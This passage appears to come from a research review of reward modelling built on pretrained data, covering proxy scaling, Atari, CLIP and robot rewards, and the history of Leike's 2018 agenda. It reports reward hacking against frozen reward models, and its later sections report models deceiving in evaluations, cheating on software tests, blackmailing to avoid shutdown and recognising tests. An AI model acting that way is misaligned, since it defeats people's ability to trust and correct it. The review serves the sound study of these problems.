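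Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies built on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The curve also fitted well when random noise changed about a third of the labels, and when the team reweighted answers using the formula for the optimal policy instead of picking the best one.

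The evidence for this exact form is weaker than the evidence for rapidly diminishing returns. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better with noisy labels, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. They also selected from a fixed policy's answers rather than training a new one.

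The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. None of the test answers in this experiment had been in a comparison, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no improvement. The proxies did improve the choice of answers because they could apply what they had learned to similar text, and that ability is the main thing pretraining contributes. The formula fits the results, but its derivation leaves out the reason that reward models work on new prompts.

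### Accurate judges and shared errors

Reward models that reason in writing before they judge are also vulnerable. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. A 32-billion-weight judge trained on Reddit votes, the gold model, rated the resulting policies. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

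When both policy and judge had 4 billion weights, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The policy trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two judges were trained by different methods, so the written reasoning may not explain the gap. But the result shows that a judge's accuracy on existing text is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained against it will perform.

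Using a language model as the gold standard also hides any error that the proxy shares with it. Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all came from the GPT-3 series. If these models inherited the same bias from pretraining, optimising against a proxy could raise both scores together, which would look like real improvement. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen-based proxies, which makes a shared bias less likely, though different companies' pretraining data probably overlap a good deal.

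### Whose judgments the reward contains

In the 2018 agenda, the reward was supposed to come from the user's feedback. When a reward model starts from a pretrained base model, part of the reward also comes from the people who wrote the pretraining text, the developers who selected and filtered it, and anyone who added synthetic documents. The user can't find this part by reading the comparisons. A reward model that starts from random weights has inductive biases too, but they don't come from anyone's writing.

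A pretrained reward model also brings back the problem of conflicting wishes, which the agenda had set aside by assuming a single user. The model already reflects many people's views, weighted partly by how much each group wrote and how much of that writing the developer kept. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is a decision about values as well as performance.

Users would regain control slowly by collecting more comparisons of the usual kind, since the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons to shrink substantially. The 164 examples that overrode the charter suggest that comparisons aimed at a particular bias might work much faster, but users would first have to know that the bias exists. Standard tests are unlikely to reveal it, because all ten reward models with these biases ranked in the top 40 on RewardBench. Scoring the whole vocabulary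 can reveal it, but so far mostly for one-word answers.

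## Video, stories and instructions as rewards for agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from text, but the 2018 agenda was mainly about agents that see and act. By the end of that year, researchers had tried to make rewards for such agents out of stories, instructions, game videos and demonstrations. From 2023 on, others built such rewards on models pretrained on images and text, so we can compare the same kinds of data before and after pretraining.

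### Stories

Leike and colleagues wrote that existing prose contains information about human intentions, citing *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, rewards an agent for acting out events in an order that occurs in people's stories. A Georgia Tech press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to rob the pharmacy, but Quixote would reward the robot for waiting in line and paying. Riedl called the technique a primitive first step towards moral reasoning in AI.

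Two companion papers show how much of the work people still had to do. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, simulated the trip to the pharmacy. They drew up the 213 permitted sequences of events and matched the events to states of the simulation, both by hand. The agent earned 10 points for an event, multiplied by the share of stories that included it, and lost 1 point for every other state. It learned to get a prescription, withdraw money and buy the drugs. When two doctors in a row failed to give it a prescription, it bought weaker drugs instead of stealing. The experiment shows that a story can work as a reward, but it used no existing prose.

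For *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), online workers wrote stories about a bank robbery. The software, Quixote, grouped similar sentences into events, worked out their usual order, and matched each event to some of the 97 actions available in a simulated bank. It compared events with actions using word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers learned from a large body of text, so Quixote did use some pretraining. But it represented a sentence by adding up the numbers for its words, so "John shoots Sally" and "Sally shoots John" had the same representation. OpenAI's pretrained reward models for summaries rarely missed this kind of difference.

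The number of different plots left after matching also fell sharply as the similarity threshold rose, from 2,936 at 0.6 to 52 at 0.7 and 3 at 0.8.

### Instructions in a grid world

The agenda's idea of a reward that depends on a written instruction came from experiments by Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. Their agent moved coloured blocks around a small grid. The reward model took an image of the grid and an instruction as input, and estimated the probability that the instruction had been carried out in the image. The agent earned a reward of 1 whenever this probability was above 50%.

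Bahdanau and colleagues trained the reward model with images of completed instructions as positive examples and the agent's own attempts as negative ones. As the agent improved, more of its successes were mislabelled as failures, so they discarded the 75% of attempts that the reward model scored highest and used only the rest as negative examples.

The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time on 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square, and did equally well on instructions held out of training. It succeeded 58% of the time on a harder task, arranging blocks into shapes such as a circle or an L. Its success rate on this task was 92% when the grid held only the four blocks needed and 24% when the grid also held four blocks of another colour.

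The amount of data was the main limitation. With 8,000 examples of completed instructions, the success rate on spatial relations was 60%, and the best results took more than 100,000 examples. A program generated the instructions in a simple grammar rather than ordinary English, and the main network had the structure of that grammar built in. A more general network without this structure still reached 97.5%, but both networks had to learn from examples what "red", "circle" and "north" meant. A program could produce these examples because the world was a grid of blocks, but people would have had to collect examples for everyday English requests about real rooms.

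### Game footage from YouTube

The most impressive early use of existing video was DeepMind's *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018), published six months before the agenda. It used three Atari games in which points are so rare that an agent acting at random finds few or none. For each game, the researchers trained a network on three unlabelled YouTube videos of people playing. Given two frames, the network had to predict how far apart they were in time, from zero to 200 frames. It also had to predict the time between a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack. To do this well, a network has to represent things like the player's position and the items collected, and ignore differences in colour and picture quality between videos.

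The team then ran another video through the network and set a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent earned 0.5 points whenever the network's representation of its screen was close enough to that of one of the next checkpoints. The table compares agents trained only on this reward with average human players and with the best earlier method, which had used demonstrations recorded in the game software.

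| Game | Average human | Earlier method | Reward from video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 4,660 | 37,233 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 57 | 54,912 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 42,457 | 98,213 |

This was unsupervised pretraining on existing video, in line with the agenda. Aytar and colleagues also tried third-person imitation learning, but made no progress with it on such long videos.

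Their reward was narrow, however, because it measured progress along one player's route through one game. Each new game needed new videos and a new network. Someone also had to pick a video of a person playing well, because the network could not distinguish good play from bad. It also could not score a better route that nobody had filmed.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari

Jan Leike and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the agenda, published another study of reward learning in games the same month. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained a policy to imitate an expert player, then improved it with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips. That many comparisons would take about nine hours at their rate of 750 an hour. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by checking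 the true game score, which let the team run many more experiments.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, and outperformed human players at Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. If an agent never does anything useful, a rater has no reason to prefer one clip over another. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

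Human raters did clearly worse than the program in three games. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The team saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models, because new comparisons could otherwise correct the loopholes as they appeared.

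In an appendix on ideas that hadn't worked, the team noted that the reward model and the policy both had to learn to interpret images from scratch. They tried giving the reward model some layers of a network already trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, but this reduced the number of comparisons needed only slightly, and only in a few games. A method for learning from unlabelled game screens didn't help much either.

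Leike and Legg had recent evidence that pretraining on images did little for a reward model, but it was weak evidence because photographs of animals and vehicles look nothing like Atari games. The team's demonstrations were also very fragile. In the games that relied on them most, the agent's score fell to zero when the software hid the score slightly differently on the agent's screen than on the demonstrator's. YouTube footage would have been useless for this method without something like the network that Aytar's team had trained.

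### A sentence as a reward function

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, removed much of the need to learn vision and vocabulary from scratch. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers). Training on pictures and their captions gives a picture and its own caption similar vectors. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity directly as a reward:

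R(s) = cos(text vector of the task, image vector of state s).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The team described each task for a simulated humanoid robot in a short phrase, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and collected no comparisons for training. The robot learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, each with a 100% success rate as judged by one of the authors. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The team suspects that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one foot.

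In 2017, Christiano and colleagues needed 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. With CLIP, one phrase was enough to teach kneeling, but kneeling is a pose that a single image can show. CLIP scores one image at a time, so it can't easily tell a backflip from a fall.

The reward also worked much better when the simulation looked realistic. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of trials. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%.

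An image can also lose similarity for reasons unrelated to the task, such as an odd background. To reduce this effect, Rocamonde and colleagues added a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", and considered only how far an image had moved from it towards the goal. If the two descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, a picture of a standing robot that matches the neutral one exactly gets a reward of 0.8 for kneeling. Without the correction, a picture of a kneeling robot against an odd background might also get 0.8. If that picture is nine tenths of the way from the neutral description to the goal, the full correction raises its reward to 0.998 and leaves the standing robot's at 0.8. A partial correction usually worked better than a full one or none, because the full version can also remove information that matters.

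The team tried four CLIP models of different sizes on the kneeling task. The robot learned it only with the largest and never succeeded with the other three, even though the rewards agreed steadily better with human labels as the models grew. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models of this family gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents.

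### Teaching reward models about failure

A real robot needs a more precise reward than a humanoid striking a pose does. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that take a video of a robot's attempt and the instruction it was given, and output a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). They started from the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, a pretrained model for images, video and text.

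One public collection of robot video, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million demonstrations, each with a written instruction, on 22 kinds of robot. Nearly all of them are successes, because people recorded them for robots to imitate. A reward model trained only on successes can do well on its training data by giving every video the top score of 5.

Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from videos of success. They changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop halfway. Pretrained models did most of this by describing the video, proposing instructions that it would only partly fulfil or not fulfil at all, and rejecting bad examples. The team added a smaller collection of real successes and failures that people had scored, for a total of 45,072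 training examples. People checked every example in the test set.

The artificial failures were essential. The table shows how far, on average, the 4-billion-weight model's scores were from the correct ones on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Training on robot data | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| All data | 0.85 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.08 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.45 |

Training on robot data without the artificial failures made the model considerably worse. The amount of existing video therefore matters less than whether it shows the distinctions the reward has to make.

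The 8-billion-weight model had the lowest error of 22 models, at 0.67. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.91. No model did well everywhere. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one laboratory's robot and 1.37 on another's, and the 8-billion-weight model's error reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

### Results on a real robot

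Lee and colleagues then used the 8-billion-weight model to train a robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward model. The arm's policy had already learned from demonstrations of many tasks. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials after training with different rewards.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
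| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With only 20 trials, the differences between the learned reward and the person could be due to chance, though both are in the same direction. The learned reward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be due to chance. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy also correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of policies trained with it.

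Human judging took fairly little labour in this experiment. Training lasted 6,000 steps and an attempt took at most 70, so someone had to judge at least 86 attempts per task, and perhaps not many more. A general reward model saves much more labour when a robot has to learn hundreds of tasks, but the team tested only two short ones and left longer tasks with several stages to future work.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) is about using vision-language models to provide rewards for robots. It cites other work on the same problem, including Robometer, which learns from comparisons between robot trajectories, and Dream2Reward, which learns only from successful demonstrations.

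### Rewards written as code

A language model can also help an agent that it never watches, by writing the reward function as a program. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, gave a language model recordings of expert and random behaviour and had it write several reward functions in Python. The software scored each program with

f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states,

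where D = e^r / (e^r + π), r is the program's reward for a state, and π is the probability that the current policy gives to the action taken there. Suppose π is always 0.5. A program that gives 2 to every expert state and −2 to every other state scores −0.31, while one that gives 0 to everything scores −1.50. The language model then saw the states that a program had handled badly and rewrote the code, and the software kept the best versions. This took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

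When an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote these programs, agents trained with them on four simulated walking and running tasks reached 83% to 98% of the score of agents trained with the true reward. GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to distinguish expert behaviour from the agent's, reached 30% to 86% with 10 demonstrations and 74% to 101% with 200.

These results may partly reflect memorisation. The four tasks are standard benchmarks whose reward functions have been online for years, and a language model could recognise the tasks from the data even though Sapora and colleagues didn't describe them to it. They guarded against this in another set of tasks, which used simulated mazes, by adding three levels of their own. If the model did recall the benchmark code, it was reusing existing text directly, which wouldn't help with a task for which nobody has written a reward function.

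A person can read a reward program and find the mistake, but the program can still have loopholes. GRACE therefore trains an agent on the best program's reward and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples. This resembles the continual correction that prevented lasting reward hacking in Atari. It also brings back the problem from the grid world, because a capable agent's successes count as failures.

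However, GRACE avoids perception, the hardest part of robotics. In the walking tasks, the program reads exact numbers for the robot's position and movement, information that a robot in a kitchen has to get from a camera.

### Why agents lag behind text

Pretraining has made it much easier to reuse existing data for agents that see and move. In 2018, a reward model needed 100,000 examples to learn a toy language, and by 2023 a phrase in English could serve as the reward. But these rewards are less reliable than those for text. Lee and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are far worse at judging robots than at judging text or images. They tested models from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

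Captions rarely contain the details a robot's reward depends on. A caption might describe a robot opening a drawer but not mention that its gripper has slipped off the handle. Examples of failure are also scarcer for robots than for text. The web is full of bad writing, and a language model can easily produce more, but someone has to film a robot failing or relabel a success as a failure.

The biggest difference is probably in the policy. Ziegler's team built both their reward model and their policy from GPT-2, which could already read and write text. Ordinary video can help a model judge an action, but it doesn't teach a robot to perform it, because it doesn't record the commands that particular robot would need. The robot arm's starting policy had to come from demonstrations on robots, and it succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials. Even a perfect reward model would therefore have had few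 successes to reinforce at first.

### Was the emphasis on video wrong?

The agenda listed video before prose, which was right but early. Aytar's team had already shown that unlabelled video could provide a strong reward in a single game, and by 2026 robot reward models normally took video as input.

But the agenda didn't predict how much learning rewards from video would depend on text. The network trained only on game footage could recognise progress only in that game. CLIP could judge tasks it had never seen because it had learned to connect images to words from their captions. Those captions already existed, so nobody had to pay for the film annotations that the agenda had discussed. When robot videos needed better annotations, pretrained models wrote most of them.

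It is unclear whether films and home videos contain much of the information about human intentions that the agenda hoped to find there. The robot videos behind RoboReward were recorded in laboratories to train or test robots. Qwen3-VL may have learned from ordinary video during pretraining, but none of these experiments measures how much that contributed. To find out, someone would have to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with ordinary video and one without, and then train each as a reward model in the same way.

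## What the cases share, and how far the agent-centred framing explains the omission

Leike and colleagues expected existing data to help with one problem, the amount of feedback people would have to give. The table compares eight projects that used such data. "Concepts" means pretraining gave the network features it could use to judge behaviour, and "labels" means the data itself showed which behaviour was better.

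| Project | Existing data | What it supplied | Human feedback still needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari from YouTube (2018) | A few videos per game | Labels, in effect | Choosing videos of good players | Worked only in the game filmed |
| GPT-2 reward models (2019) | Web text | Concepts | 5,000 to 60,000 choices | Copied sentences |
| Forum votes (2021, 2025) | Web text and votes | Concepts and labels | Comparisons for the final task | Little help with taste |
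| InstructGPT (2022) | Web text | Concepts | 13,000 answers, 33,000 rankings | Too much hedging |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Web text | Concepts | 16 principles, 135,296 comparisons | Preachy answers |
| CLIP rewards (2023) | Captioned images | Concepts | A phrase per task | Poses only, and not all of them |
| Endogenous reward (2025) | Web text | Concepts, and supposedly labels | None beyond earlier chat training | Favours common answers |
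| RoboReward (2026) | Images, text and robot videos | Concepts and examples of success | Some scored attempts | Hardly any examples of failure |

In most of these projects, pretraining supplied the concepts and people chose among them, by comparing outputs or by writing down what they wanted. The total amount of feedback didn't fall over time. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for a simulated robot in 2017, far fewer than InstructGPT needed. Pretraining let researchers attempt much harder tasks with an amount of feedback they could still collect. That is a bigger benefit than the single tick for existing data in the agenda's table suggests.

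The failures have two main causes. GPT-2's copying, InstructGPT's hedging and Constitutional AI's preachiness all came from feedback, based on raters or principles, that rewarded something close to the unwanted behaviour. A better grasp of language doesn't prevent this. With CLIP and RoboReward, the existing data lacked a distinction needed for the reward, such as the difference between a robot that finishes a task and one that stops halfway.

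Forum votes are the clearest exception to the pattern, because readers had already made the comparisons. The YouTube experiment is another, because it used no language and its labels came from the order of the frames in a good player's video. These cases are all published projects, however, and researchers are less likely to publish attempts in which existing data didn't help.

### Data without labels

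One explanation for why the agenda gave so little weight to pretraining is that it treated existing data as unlabelled material, not as a source of concepts. Its section on existing data fits this explanation, as does its discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that scheme, a person and a machine work together, but only the person knows the reward function. Both start from the same prior, which assigns a probability to every reward function the person might have.

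Leike and colleagues objected that this merely replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. The objection is fair if somebody has to write the prior down, but a network pretrained on text already has something like a prior, which probably favours reward functions that depend on things like politeness or accuracy. Leike and colleagues had identified the need for a prior, which pretraining would later meet, but they didn't suggest getting one from text.

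This explanation mostly describes the omission rather than accounting for it. In section 4.1, the same authors conjectured that an agent with the right concepts would be easier to align, so they clearly understood the value of such concepts. They expected an agent to get them from tasks in the world, and that expectation also needs explaining.

### Agents that learn from scratch

Another explanation is that the paper assumed each agent would learn its task from scratch and that progress would come from better reinforcement learning. The best evidence is section 2.2, which lists the ways to raise or lower an agent's performance: the learning algorithm, the number of training steps, the training environments, the size of the model, how far ahead the agent plans and how much it searches. The list doesn't include anything the network might have learned before training began.

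Leike's own career also suggests this. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that he had moved from theory to experiments after two DeepMind results convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was promising. The results were DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, and AlphaGo.

But "from scratch" is too strong, because the conjecture in section 4.1 is about agents that have already learned other things. In the section on recursive reward modelling, Leike and colleagues also suggest that the agent and its helpers might share parameters, or be copies of one agent in different roles. Ziegler's team did something similar by making a policy and a reward model from two copies of GPT-2. The assumption that agents would have gained any prior knowledge by acting fits the agenda better.

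### Games with a hidden score

Games were also the easiest place to run experiments. Leike and colleagues call their programme "shovel-ready" and recommend hiding a game's built-in score from the learning algorithm. Researchers can then use the score both to simulate a person's feedback and to check what the reward model has learned. Summaries have no built-in score, so OpenAI had to pay people to find out whether its policies were improving.

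Experiments in games were convenient, but they could hardly have shown how much pretraining on text would help, because knowledge of ordinary English is of little use in Pong. In the nearest test, Ibarz and colleagues reused layers trained on photographs, which barely reduced the number of comparisons needed. A team that relied on such results had little reason to expect more from pretraining.

The choice of games explains why the agenda lacks evidence better than it explains why the agenda lacks the idea, because many of the agenda's examples, such as reviewing a research paper, involve language.

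By 2019, games had become an awkward way to test recursive reward modelling. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute that year, Leike said researchers needed a task that was too hard for people to judge unaided but easy enough for current systems to attempt. He considered chess, where helper agents could colour the squares under threat so that an amateur could recognise checkmate. But he didn't think this would impress anyone, because machines already played chess well without recursive reward modelling. Summarising long documents looks like a more natural candidate, since a person has to read the whole document to judge a summary, but the helper agents would need to be able to read.

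### Imitation, and language as a channel

Leike and his co-authors on the agenda also discounted imitation because it would not exceed human performance. Their favourite example of the superhuman performance they wanted was AlphaGo's Move 37, a winning move that no human would have recommended. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that imitation learning could not produce systems that outperform people in this way.

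Move 37 is an odd example to use against imitation, because the AlphaGo that played it had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Researchers could have concluded that imitation makes a good first stage. In 2017, though, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat that version 100 games to none. To a DeepMind researcher in 2018, imitation may well have seemed unnecessary as well as limited.

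Imitation is necessary for language, because there is nothing like the rules of Go that would let a system discover English by playing against itself. The doubt about imitation therefore helps to explain why the agenda presents imitation as an alternative to reward modelling. That doubt has less to do with thinking in terms of agents, since someone who cared only about chatbots could have shared it.

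A further, partial explanation is that the paper treats language as a channel for instructing an agent and not as the material it learns from. Its first proposal for natural language fits this explanation, but the paper then suggests giving language a central part in the agent's training.

Section 7.5 of the agenda describes a question-answering system that learns to imitate an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, it first answers three smaller questions: how many people live there, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples keep. The system works entirely in language, but Leike and colleagues take its command of language for granted. They discuss how to make it faster and more consistent, but not how it would learn to read the question or know anything about Denmark.

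### Timing

None of this may be needed to explain an omission in November 2018, when GPT was five months old and GPT-2 didn't exist.

Leike's OpenAI co-authors from 2017, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had much the same background in games. Ten months after the agenda appeared, they co-wrote the paper on GPT-2 reward models with Geoffrey Irving, whose feedback the agenda also acknowledges. Their experience with agents evidently didn't stop them from changing direction once they had a network that could generate text. They also had an advantage over DeepMind's team, because GPT's lead author, Alec Radford, was a colleague.

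The omission was therefore short-lived in the field, and what Leike's team knew in 2018 probably explains most of it. The agent-centred framing is better at explaining why the team didn't follow at once. In December 2019, three months after the GPT-2 paper, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that people would want to build agents and that safety researchers couldn't restrict themselves to question-answering systems. He said that even writing an email is a sequence of decisions about which websites to open and which characters to type.

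By then the focus on agents was deliberate. Leike said that nobody knew whether deep reinforcement learning would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, but that safety researchers should take the possibility seriously and plan for it. He also wanted the field to pursue many approaches in parallel. Having one team concentrate on agents while another laboratory works on language models fits that advice.

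Of the explanations above, the assumption that agents learn by acting and the choice of games follow most directly from the agent-centred framing. Together they explain the agenda's emphasis. Despite this framing, the agenda still mentions pretraining and makes the conjecture that best explains why pretraining succeeded.

### Leike's later accounts

Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021. In December 2022, he published a post in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, giving five reasons for optimism about OpenAI's approach to alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces part of the post. That part and his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours describe the same expected path to AGI, through agents that learned from games and knew little about people. The post adds that these agents would have started from scratch and pursued simple scores, such as surviving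 or winning.

Leike's later account is the most direct support for the agent-centred explanation, because he was the agenda's lead author. But he was describing a general expectation, and he wrote four years after the agenda, in a post arguing that things had turned out better than expected. The agenda itself, with its conjecture about concepts such as fairness, was less pessimistic.

In July 2023, Leike told Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that language models come "preloaded" with knowledge of what people care about, which was part of his first reason for optimism. He had also been surprised by how well reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked. In 2017 he had worried that training one network against another would be as unreliable as it was in generative adversarial networks, the image generators of the time. He now put the chance that some version of OpenAI's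 plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

His optimism didn't rest on human feedback alone. That summer he told Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, that the method wouldn't scale to systems whose work people can't evaluate. Raters want a model to learn to avoid mistakes, but it may learn to avoid only the mistakes people would notice. Pretraining doesn't settle which of these the model learns, because both behaviours are equally consistent with the raters' feedback.

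### Base models as simulators

Leike's accounts treat language models as a better starting point for agents. "Simulators", a 2022 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, criticised agent-first thinking more radically. Janus argued that alignment researchers had mostly theorised about agents, and that their inherited categories (agent, oracle, genie and tool) fit GPT-3 badly. In janus's view, a network trained to predict text is a simulator that can continue a document as many different characters would, and a character's goals aren't the network's.

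The essay challenges the claim in Leike and colleagues' 2018 agenda that if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimising for. With a pretrained policy, the reward function is only part of the answer, because the policy also inherits a range of characters from its base model.

A commenter on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, the forum thread about Leike's December 2022 post, applied this view to RLHF. On this account, human feedback picks out some of the characters that a language model can already play and makes them stable, but doesn't teach the model anything.

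Suppose a base model answers a request for advice as a careful adviser 30% of the time and as a flatterer 70% of the time, and the reward for the adviser's answers is higher by 2. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the optimal policy answers as the adviser 76% of the time, so the reward makes a behaviour the base model already had more common.

The claim that feedback teaches nothing is still too strong. The formula describes the end point of training for a given penalty. If the penalty is weak and training is long, a policy can improve gradually, as each update makes some rare behaviour more common and further training builds on it. The simulator view fits the lightly tuned models of 2022 better than models trained for a long time on the results of their actions.

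Leike mentioned to Filan the hypothesis that pretrained models are collections of personas. If it is right, a belief that researchers find represented inside a network may belong to somebody the network is modelling, which complicates any attempt to find out what the model itself believes.

### Understanding values and acting on them

By 2023 large language models could clearly discuss human values well, and people disagreed about how reassuring this was. Matthew Barnett argued in a LessWrong post that year that this ability undermined an old reason for pessimism. Writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to specify human values in a form a machine could use, yet GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He concluded that the model in effect provided a usable specification.

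Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never expected a highly intelligent system to misunderstand people, and that the difficulty was making it care. Barnett had anticipated this reply. His argument was about whether people could obtain a specification they could inspect and use, not about what a superintelligence would understand. If a model understands human values while it is still weak, people can use its judgments to train later systems, but by the time a dangerous system has worked those values out for itself, it may be too late.

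Leike partly agrees with both sides. He told Filan that the challenge was to get a model to act on its knowledge of what people want, and that he didn't expect ignorance to be the obstacle. He compared the danger to a very competent sociopath, who knows exactly what other people want and decides not to do it.

Filan doubted even the first part. He said that if he couldn't write down how a superintelligence should behave, a model couldn't extract the answer from his writing. Leike replied that a capable model could still predict how Filan would react to a particular situation. A reward model needs this ability because it has to judge particular cases, which doesn't require a general theory of what is good. Leike's reply is weaker for situations so unfamiliar that Filan wouldn't know what to think.

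Others doubt that pretraining teaches all the relevant values. One commenter on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* argued that if it did, RLHF would be unnecessary, and asked how anyone could tell which values were missing. But a model may need human feedback even if it understands values perfectly, because it also has to learn which of the many views in its training data should guide its answers.

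*My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) describes two separate research problems. The first is to find out how accurately a language model represents human values, especially in the unusual situations a near-term AGI is likely to meet. The second is to work out how to "bind" an agent to those values through reinforcement learning.

The separation fits reward learning well. Barnett's argument is strongest for the reward model, which only has to evaluate outputs and so can be useful without having goals. The policy has to act, so the replies apply to it. The accident in Ziegler's project is a small example of the difference. The reward model could distinguish good continuations from bad ones, but a reversed sign trained the policy to produce the bad ones.

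In the thread about his 2022 post, Leike agreed that motives matter, but thought it important whether they come from a reward model, which researchers can test extensively, or from an opaque optimisation process inside the network. Another commenter on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* worried that a system with bad motives might choose outputs that manipulate the person judging it, which would make its behaviour much harder to evaluate.

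Some evidence suggests that current models act on what they understand, at least in ordinary cases. *Alignment is proven tractable* gives the example of a child asking where to find the farm the family dog has gone to. A language model inferred what had happened and told the child to ask their parents. The post concludes that the alignment problem is tractable, though not solved, because developers can now get human intentions into a model to some extent.

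Examples like this can't settle the dispute. Leike described to Wiblin one system that wants to help and another that only pretends to while people are watching. Both would answer the child the same way. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network or find situations where the system doesn't expect anyone to check.

### The return of the agent

Since 2024, developers have trained language models with far more reinforcement learning, often on long tasks that involve using a computer. This has made the agenda's picture of an agent in an environment relevant again.

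Some optimistic arguments had explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents. One was the argument in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that pretraining followed by light RLHF was not a plausible way to produce a model that schemes against its developers. A commenter on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* said that agents are a harder case because large-scale training on agentic tasks rewards a model for consequences, and it is difficult to set exactly the right constraints on how the model achieves them.

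In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed how this had gone. He had grown nervous in early 2025 because the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning behaved badly. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, its o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests. Most of these models would also blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

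Anthropic measures alignment with an auditing model that tries to provoke misbehaviour in a test scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model that judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 was a lot more aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 in November was better still. Leike considers the measure very imperfect but the best available. Some models can detect when they are being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement.

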